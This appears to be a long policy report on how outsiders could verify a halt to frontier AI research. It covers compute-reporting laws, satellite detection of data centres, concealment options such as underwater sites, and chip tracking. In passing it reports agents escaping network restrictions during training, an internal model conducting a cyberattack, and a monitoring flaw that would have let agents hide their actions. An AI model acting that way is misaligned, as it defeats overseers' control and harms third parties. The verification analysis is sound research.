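Flyorov noticed the missing papers because he knew what physicists would normally have published. After a halt to AI research, a lack of papers would be expected, so it would prove little about whether research was continuing in secret. It might still be revealing if particular people disappeared from universities and companies, as long as someone knew what they had been working on.

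### Why some work moved and some stopped

| What was restricted | Who wanted to continue | How easy the work was to recognise | Who could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Governments | Very easy | Each government, from a distance | Signatories moved their tests underground |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | The Soviet government | Hard, because it resembled medical research | Nobody | A secret programme grew |
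| Nuclear weapons work in Iraq | The Iraqi government | Possible at some sites with access | Inspectors, at declared sites only | About ten years of hidden work |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Individual scientists | Fairly easy for colleagues | Other scientists | No known evasion |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Individual laboratories | Often disputed | The funding agency | Some work stopped; any shift abroad is unmeasured |
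| Stem-cell research, 2001–09 | Scientists, some US states and other countries | Easy, because scientists published it | Federal funders, for their own grants | Some work moved to other funders and partners |

State sponsorship matters a great deal. The two big secret programmes belonged to governments, which could fund them, protect their staff and punish anyone who talked. The scientists in the biology cases had careers to lose and no state to hide them. This fits Scher's expectation that companies and academics would mostly obey a halt, but it gives little reason to expect the same of military programmes.

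A large physical footprint helps verification only if outsiders can recognise it. Anyone with the right instruments could identify an atmospheric nuclear explosion, but a biological weapons plant could pass for a vaccine factory. Satellites have made some preparations for nuclear tests easier to spot, though finding a tunnel does not show whether a government will test a bomb in it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial satellite images to find new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur test site.

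The right to visit undeclared sites allowed inspectors to find the programme in Iraq, though Iraq's recent defeat in war also helped. The same rights might work less well against a powerful state that had not been defeated, because it could delay the inspectors or refuse to admit them.

Displacement was also greater where a legal alternative existed. Underground testing and privately funded stem-cell research were allowed, so people could switch to them without hiding. The recombinant DNA moratorium left fewer alternatives, but scientists were asked to wait only a few months.

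Six cases are too few to separate these causes. Governments tend to have more money, larger sites and better secrecy together, and the treaties without inspectors may have lacked them because someone already wanted to cheat. A frontier AI project would need large facilities, as in the nuclear cases, and would resemble legal work, as in the biological ones, so we can't tell from either history how easily a government could hide it.

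### The programmes nobody found

The historical record includes only secret programmes that were eventually exposed, so the known cases must understate how often people evade a ban. They may also make detection look quicker than it is. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme from a defector and of the Iraqi one after a war. Without those events, both might have stayed hidden for much longer.

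Nuclear testing provides a rare check on how much secret activity outsiders can detect, because a government later opened its records. In December 1993 the United States disclosed 204 underground tests that it had never announced. The main reason for the secrecy was to hide them from Moscow, according to The Independent's *Secret US nuclear tests*. The tests were legal under the 1963 treaty. Norris and Cochran report that outsiders had already detected 111 of them, or 54%, mainly from seismic records. Outsiders missed the rest even though the tests took place in a known area that people were watching closely. Independent experts had estimated that there were about 118 secret tests, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported, which was only slightly more than the number they had detected.

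Public records may exaggerate how well a programme was hidden from the government it was meant to deceive, because intelligence agencies have better sensors than university seismologists and rarely publish what they know. Fieldhouse and Norris note that in December 1986 the Soviet newspaper Pravda counted 24 recent American tests, including four that the United States had not announced.

World totals had a similar gap. In 1987 Fieldhouse and Norris published a count of 1,622 nuclear explosions up to the end of 1986. The later figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* add up to 1,880 for the same period, so outsiders had missed about one in seven. Some cases are still unsettled. The Arms Control Association leaves the Vela incident, a suspected atmospheric test in 1979, out of its tally because no government has officially confirmed it. Independent experts see strong evidence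 that Israel carried out the test with South African help.

The record can also omit a halt's successes. A government that decides against a secret programme because it expects to be caught may leave no evidence of the decision. Historians can count the programmes that came to light, but they don't know how many stayed hidden or never began, so they can't work out how often halts push research into secrecy and apply that rate to AI.

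## What outsiders can see now and what compute reporting would add

Much frontier AI research already happens out of public view. Companies train models they don't announce, use them internally for months, and publish little about how they made them. Anyone monitoring a halt would therefore start without reliable knowledge of what the companies had been doing before it.

### Models the public hasn't seen

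In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI was not hiding models and had no complete internal system much more advanced than its public ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. That may have been true, but outsiders had only his word for it. Hugging Face was attacked nine months later, and in August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal-only research model, about as large as its GPT-5.6 Sol, had carried out most of the attack.

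Anthropic also had unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders know this only because Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, look at its internal data.

A company can use a model long before customers get it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stage of "internal deployment" between research and release, when employees use a new model for practical work. Much of that work is AI research, so an unreleased model may already be helping to build the next one.

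The companies also explain less than they used to. In 2020 OpenAI published the design, training method and data behind GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed results on how a model's abilities depend on its size, data and compute. In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls today's disclosure minimal. One of its examples is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a program can check. This training has driven much of the recent progress, but outsiders still poorly understand how its scale affects what models can do.

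As a result, outsiders can disagree with insiders even about how fast AI is improving. In August, tests by the independent research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up, as IFP reports, while Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hasn't otherwise changed. Results from Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument very hard to defend.

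A company that delays a release because the model isn't safe enough still has the model, and may go on training its successor. If companies slow their releases but not their research, the public will see less of the most advanced work, even though nobody intended to hide it.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, so these pauses are a useful test of what outsiders can confirm. Both pauses were voluntary, short and widely reported.

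The August pause first became public on August 7, when Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI was pausing work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other jobs involving Astra were still on hold until they met new security rules. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

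The two-week pause was much narrower than a halt. The post does not mention pre-training, the earlier and usually very expensive stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. As worded, the pause also left out research models that OpenAI did not plan to release, although one of those had driven most of the July attack. The company had separately restricted its research clusters right after that attack and had since let some of the work there resume. The post does not give chip counts, locations or the sizes of the paused runs.

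The second pause followed an incident on September 20. During a training exercise that was supposed to be offline, an AI agent got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shutdown failed and that staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after an alert. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the company's public services ran as normal, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

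OpenAI announced this pause on September 25. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that three days later the company said it would also delay the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI resumed training on October 1, which it counted as 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

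But the company did not announce the restart until October 23. The public learned of the pause five days after it started and of the restart 22 days after it happened. During those 22 days, a reader of the news would reasonably have thought that OpenAI's most advanced training was still on hold. There is no sign that the company meant to mislead anyone, and it had never promised to report the restart at once. Still, an outsider who could monitor the training could have learned of the restart without waiting for a blog post.

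Outsiders did check some related matters. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI investigate the July attack, and METR briefly investigated how the agents had behaved. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to METR's *Updates*. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

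None of this confirmed that training had stopped. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's fullest account of its new procedures, mentions the pauses and says that its Safety Advisory Group may review safety decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both bodies belong to OpenAI. Electricity use at its data centres would probably have revealed little either, since OpenAI could have given idle chips other work.

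Outsiders still have good reasons to believe OpenAI. Delaying a model costs money, and many employees would have known if the pause were fake. That might be enough for a rival deciding whether to stop its own training, but probably not for a foreign government deciding whether to give up a military advantage.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR saw much more at Anthropic than any outsider has seen of OpenAI's pauses. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic employees. METR published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

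METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though it was very unsure of that figure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

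METR acknowledges weaknesses in the estimate. It relies on an index of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's speed.

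KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone with access to only the public report could not have known this.

Readers of METR's assessment have a similar problem, however. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say that redactions had affected the report. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations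 were unsure how to fit it together. METR therefore said the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could make the risks worse by helping others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). IFP thinks companies usually overrate this danger, since most frontier developers in the United States and China probably know the general technical facts already. But it makes an exception for new breakthroughs, and a method that had doubled the speed of research might well be one.

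McCandlish's worry would be much more serious under a halt. If inspectors published how a leading laboratory had sped up its research, a covert project could use the same methods, but if they published only their conclusions, everyone else would have to trust the inspectors. METR takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. As an American nonprofit that works by invitation, it would still have trouble reassuring the Chinese government.

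Redactions on this scale are avoidable. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, with exceptions noted in the text, none of them had removed information important to the report's conclusions. But all these reviews required the companies' consent, and a company with something to hide could have refused.

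### The American reporting rules that came and went

Compute reporting would replace some of this goodwill with a legal duty for developers to tell an authority about large training runs or chip clusters.

The United States imposed such a duty for about 15 months. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or planning to, had to tell the government about the training, the security around it, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

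The order also covered hardware. Owners had to report the location and total power of any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 FLOP per second, if its chips were in one data centre and had fast connections between them. That is about 100,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Each reporting duty covered cases the other missed. A cluster half that size did not have to be reported, but it could complete a training run large enough to require reporting in only two months. If a developer with a very large cluster did not report a run, officials would still know that the cluster existed and could ask what the developer was using it for.

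In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have reported every quarter on what they were doing or planned to do within six months, and then answered the bureau's questions. The bureau thought no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. METR sent comments on safety testing and security that October. The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

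Even this rule would have revealed little about a pause like OpenAI's. Officials could have learned from a quarterly report which large runs the company was planning and on which clusters, but not that a run stopped on September 20 and started again on October 1. The information would also have gone to the American government and not to the public or China, so it would have given a foreign rival no more confidence than a blog post.

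### The European Union, California and New York

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could perform in about three days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, keep technical documents and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

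These powers are real but limited, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on sale or into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the internal tests during which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped and hacked other companies. But the Act seems to reach some work before release, since a developer may have to notify the Commission while a model is still in training. Reuters reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, which may test the lawyers' argument.

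California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

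Neither state requires developers to report a training run as such. IFP notes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI said in May 2026 that it had written a new framework in response to California's law, and also cited the EU's code of practice for developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

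SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, so a company that announced a safety pause and secretly kept training might break the law. Employees who reported it would have some legal protection. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that spends billions on chips, though the scandal could cost it far more.

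Three bills in Congress would add federal duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers publish how they decide to use a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from such use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require a report when an internal model shows that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would protect employees who report dangers or violations. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

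| Measure | Compute threshold | Main information required | Who receives it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Runs above 10^26 FLOP; clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second | Training, security, test results; location and size of clusters | US government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department rule, 2024 | About the same | Quarterly reports on current and planned work | US government | Never completed |
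| EU AI Act | Runs above 10^25 FLOP | Notification, technical documents, risks, serious incidents | European Commission | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Runs above 10^26 FLOP | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, risks of internal use | Partly the public, partly the state | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Runs above 10^26 FLOP | Safety framework, incidents | Partly the public, partly the state | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

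The American order, the only one of these rules no longer in force, came closest to what a monitor of a halt would want. It required reports on clusters as well as models, and it applied whether or not a model was for sale.

### What the reports would miss

Under a reporting law, officials learn only about the runs that developers declare. If a developer illegally fails to report a run, officials can't tell from the reports that it is missing. They need another source, such as an employee, a chip seller or a satellite image.

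A lot of important work could also legally stay below the threshold. The EU counts compute separately for each model, so a company could train ten experimental models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, use 9 × 10^25 in total, and have no duty to notify anyone. Its researchers might learn more from ten such experiments than from one large run. The American order's cluster rule had a similar gap. It counted only chips in a single data centre, so it would not have covered five sites with 20,000 H100s each.

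Better algorithms also weaken these thresholds. If they cut the compute needed to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, well below every threshold in the table. The Commission can lower its figure without new legislation, but it would have to do so repeatedly, and each reduction would cover more developers who pose no particular danger.

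METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a regulator could also miss an acceleration in capabilities even with perfect compute reports. Faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration there, so the reports would have shown training growing at about its usual rate while capabilities improved twice as fast. A report triggered by what a model can do, as in the AI Incident Reporting Act, would be more likely to reveal this. But the developer would have to run the tests and interpret them honestly, and Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

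The AI Act applies to the European market, so it does not cover a secret foreign programme that sells nothing there. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law covers some internal use, but the state has little practical power over a federal weapons laboratory and none over a foreign one.

### Who would obey

Compute reporting is most useful against established companies, which have the most to lose by breaking the law. IFP thinks the United States might be able to enforce limits on its own companies today without new technology, by threatening legal action.

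A duty to report training runs would also give employees a violation to take to a regulator if their company hid a run, which would otherwise be only a trade secret. Reporting is therefore a reasonable answer to the fear that a halt would lead to unannounced work inside the leading companies. It would not catch every case, but managers who wanted to hide a run would have to ask their staff to help break the law.

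A covert project has no such reason to comply. A group prepared to break a ban on training will also break a rule that requires it to report its training. The reporting rule might lengthen the group's sentence if it is caught, but it doesn't help anyone find the group. When the sponsor is a government, the reports may go to the same officials who run the secret programme, or the government may exempt the programme from reporting.

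Honest reports can still help officials find undeclared chips. If officials know how many chips the factories sold and where most of them are, they can concentrate on finding the rest. This works only if the sales records are reliable and someone checks the reports.

### What the Institute for Progress proposes

IFP's August 2026 report responds to the AI employees who had asked the government to prepare for a slowdown. It proposes 23 measures but does not recommend a halt. IFP thinks the measures would be worth having even if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than those employees fear. About half of the measures concern what governments and the public can see.

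IFP wants companies to publish much more about their research, including how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, how they divide compute between training, experiments and customers, and how much of the research AI is doing. The compute breakdown would be particularly useful for checking a pause, because a real pause should change how companies divide their compute. But IFP wants this disclosure to be voluntary. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Companies could therefore still withhold most of the figures needed to monitor a halt.

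IFP wants the government's own experts to have a bigger role. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. IFP had earlier suggested a staff of 184 for the office. CAISI could place some of them inside AI companies, much like the evaluators Amodei wants. This would be a considerable change, because President Trump's administration has so far encouraged companies to police themselves.

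IFP wants a consortium of government, industry and charities to develop technology for verifying agreements with other countries. By its count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification. The consortium would provide hardware for experiments, build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify, and hold a contest in which teams made mock agreements about how to use their chips. Teams could win prizes by cheating without getting caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. IFP also wants a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, modelled on the agency's work in the 1960s on detecting Soviet nuclear tests. That precedent is encouraging because seismologists learned a lot once governments paid for the research.

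Other proposals don't depend on anyone's cooperation. American intelligence agencies would gather more information on Chinese laboratories, their managers and researchers, the officials who regulate them and the companies that supply their chips. They would use spies, intercepted communications, satellite images, heat sensors and records of chip sales to work out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and what they use it for. This part of the plan is the most relevant to a covert state project, though it would do nothing to reassure China about secret American ones.

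IFP wants the agencies to start early because governments may seek a deal before the verification devices are ready. Intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking.

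## Finding hidden data centres and missing chips

Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared compute by searching for the buildings, which use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, or by comparing the number of chips factories have made with the number declared. They may find a building without learning who uses it, or learn that 100,000 chips are missing without having any idea where they are.

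Koopmanschap and Barten think finding existing chips in undeclared places is the part of verification most likely to fail. Inspectors can cut the power to a facility they know about and follow new chips from the factory. But if they can't find hidden sites, they will monitor only the compute that governments choose to show them.

### What a data centre looks like from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts look for. The main hall is usually a very large building with a flat, pale roof. Rows of backup generators, an electrical substation, and cooling equipment with large round fans stand nearby. A warehouse may be just as big, but it has loading bays for trucks and none of this machinery. Layouts vary, and in hot, dry countries the substation may be indoors.

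Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in 2024 that analysts would struggle to work out from images how many chips a site had, what type they were or how much power they used. The Federation replies that images are still useful for following construction and making broad estimates of capacity. It compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with the companies' announcements and found that these did not always match the work on the ground. A government's declarations under a treaty would need the same kind of check.

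Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so photographing all of it once at the lowest price would cost roughly $144 million. The cheapest images may be too coarse, but a large government has its own satellites and could afford to look often. Deciding which of the millions of buildings in the images to inspect would be harder.

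Analysts have their best chance of finding a hidden data centre while it is being built. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a satellite that passes over every month could photograph the work about 20 times. A sponsor who puts chips in an existing building avoids most of this exposure.

### From 100,000 chips down to 100

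An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment use about a kilowatt, so 10,000 of them need about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the detectable signs of a data centre weaken as it gets smaller.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building might cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is unusual.

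A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and an analyst would find nothing in a satellite image to identify it.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres use power at a steady rate day and night, whereas most businesses use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. A large steady load is therefore a reason to investigate a building, but it doesn't prove the building contains AI chips.

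The number of candidates also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, they would also have to consider millions of ordinary businesses with similar electricity use.

| H100-equivalents | Power | From above | In electricity records | People who might talk |
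|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Large cooling plant and power equipment; difficult to conceal | A very large load, if the site uses the grid | Many builders, suppliers and staff |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Unusually heavy cooling for the building's size | Visible, but similar to some factories | Fewer, though construction still takes a crew |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling like a hospital's or hotel's | Similar to many mid-size businesses | A small staff |
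| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | Similar to millions of businesses | Perhaps a handful |

Other methods mostly help to confirm a suspicion. Drones and aircraft can take closer pictures, but a state can keep them out of its airspace. Instruments that pick up vibration or electrical emissions have to be near the site. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little about training, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building.

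Agencies can catch more sites by combining methods. If satellites would catch a site 70% of the time and electricity records 50% of the time, together they would catch it 85% of the time, provided the two kinds of failure were unrelated. That assumption is reasonable for a data centre nobody is trying to hide, but less reasonable for a hidden one. A government that disguised a building would probably try to hide its electricity use too, and a site that generates its own power never appears in a utility's records.

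### How good the evidence for 10 megawatts is

The limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on a single analysis. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to find data centres in satellite images. It detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range or a little above it.

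Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the program recognised, and a perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence. A program that misses 14% of large data centres would still find all 20 in a sample of 20 about 5% of the time. Inspectors would also have to check false alarms. If the program searched ten million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, there would be 10,000 of them.

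Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence is thin and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research suggests. Their reasoning about cooling equipment supports a detection limit near 10 megawatts, since cooling towers become economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. But nobody has measured the limit precisely, and it would be a mistake to write a treaty as though they had.

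Catalogues of known data centres are a better guide to what outsiders have found. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public reports to list more than 500 systems, which it estimated were 10–20% of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a newer catalogue, which began in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds candidates through news reports, satellite images and earlier work, then uses permits and company documents to estimate each site's capacity.

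When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote their paper, this catalogue covered sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but coverage clearly grew fast once Epoch AI put more work into it, so much of what was missing earlier had not been hidden.

Still, the catalogue has little information about small sites. Epoch AI puts the total capacity of 99 sites at 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 206 megawatts each, or 20 times the size at which satellite detection seems to become unreliable. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss some obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Rodriguez and Cox cite a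 more optimistic estimate from Plan A, that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Even if that is right, the other 1% would be about 200,000 of the 20.2 million chips.

### Whistleblowers and defectors

People who work in a disguised building may know what it is for, even if it looks ordinary from above. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers, and some also include interviews with researchers or checks on where they work. Smaller sites are harder to find this way too, because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

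If each person who knows about a site has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a site known to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of exposure that year, and a site known to ten has a 1% chance. Informants could therefore be a strong check on a site with 100,000 chips, but they are unlikely to expose the smallest sites that satellites miss.

The reporting rate is invented, and a closed state might have a much lower one. The Soviet Union kept the scale of its biological weapons programme secret for about 15 years, even though perhaps 60,000 people worked on it at its peak. If 0.1% of them had reported it each year, dozens of people would have come forward annually. Many staff may not have known what their work was for, and those who did had no safe way to tell a foreign government. Rewards and offers of asylum might raise the rate, but probably more in California than in a closed military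 town.

A tip is also useless if nobody can act on it. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, in which a party that suspects a violation can demand a visit. Without that right, the accused government could simply deny an informant's report.

### Sites that someone has deliberately hidden

Everything so far, including the 10-megawatt limit, applies only if the owner isn't hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers cannot rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site of 100,000 would be difficult but not impossible to conceal. They say researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment, so this range is quite uncertain.

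In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, one of the few detailed studies of hidden data centres, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could train a frontier model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that this would take 150–200 megawatts. Existing projects are much smaller. Microsoft ran 864 servers on 240 kilowatts off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese facility near Shanghai, only partly submerged, was operating at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

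Powering and cooling an underwater data centre would be manageable. Existing undersea cables can carry far more electricity than it would need, and the sea would carry away the heat. Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one every half hour. A technician on land can simply replug a cable, but an underwater operator would need a very large stock of spare equipment or would have to keep bringing capsules to the surface.

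Once the site was running, outsiders would probably not see it. Its heat would usually disperse before warming the surface noticeably. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers, but they would have to be fairly close, probably in the suspected country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also make similar sounds.

Construction would be easier to spot. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes much the same skill as building the capsules, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, so analysts could watch the shipyards and follow the ships. Repairs would also bring vessels back to the same place repeatedly.

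Teague and colleagues conclude that a determined state could hide a data centre underwater, but only at great cost, and that hiding one on land would be easier. A disguised industrial building can receive its equipment in ordinary deliveries, and underground sites are much easier to maintain than underwater ones. The study therefore gives verifiers less reason to worry about the seabed than about old mines and factories, where they would do better to look first.

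### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore see nearly every new chip.

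Inspectors would record each chip after manufacture and track it through testing, packaging and delivery until it was installed in a declared data centre. MIRI's team suggests cameras in the factories and manual counts of the parts at each stage, including defective ones, so that nobody could write off a working chip as scrap and take it away. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the agreement halt production at any factory that refuses to let inspectors track its output.

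For chips that already exist, the calculation is simple:

missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips confirmed destroyed

Even a 1% error in the total of 20.2 million chips is about 202,000 chips, enough for two clusters of 100,000. Verifiers could count new chips one by one, but for old ones they would depend on companies' billing and warranty records.

Public information already accounts for most of the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That would limit the size of any hidden cluster, but a cluster of a million chips would still be very large. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where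 it is, since a large company may have dozens of sites.

A verification system based on tracking TSMC's chips would miss China's own chips. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses the company's Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China's chip industry is well behind, but it is large enough to matter, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

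A secret chip factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build one for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too big and complex. A secret factory would be more feasible if older, simpler chips became good enough for dangerous work, but it would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

If factory tracking worked, the hidden stock could no longer grow. Agencies would then have only the old chips to search for.

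### What smuggling shows about chip tracking

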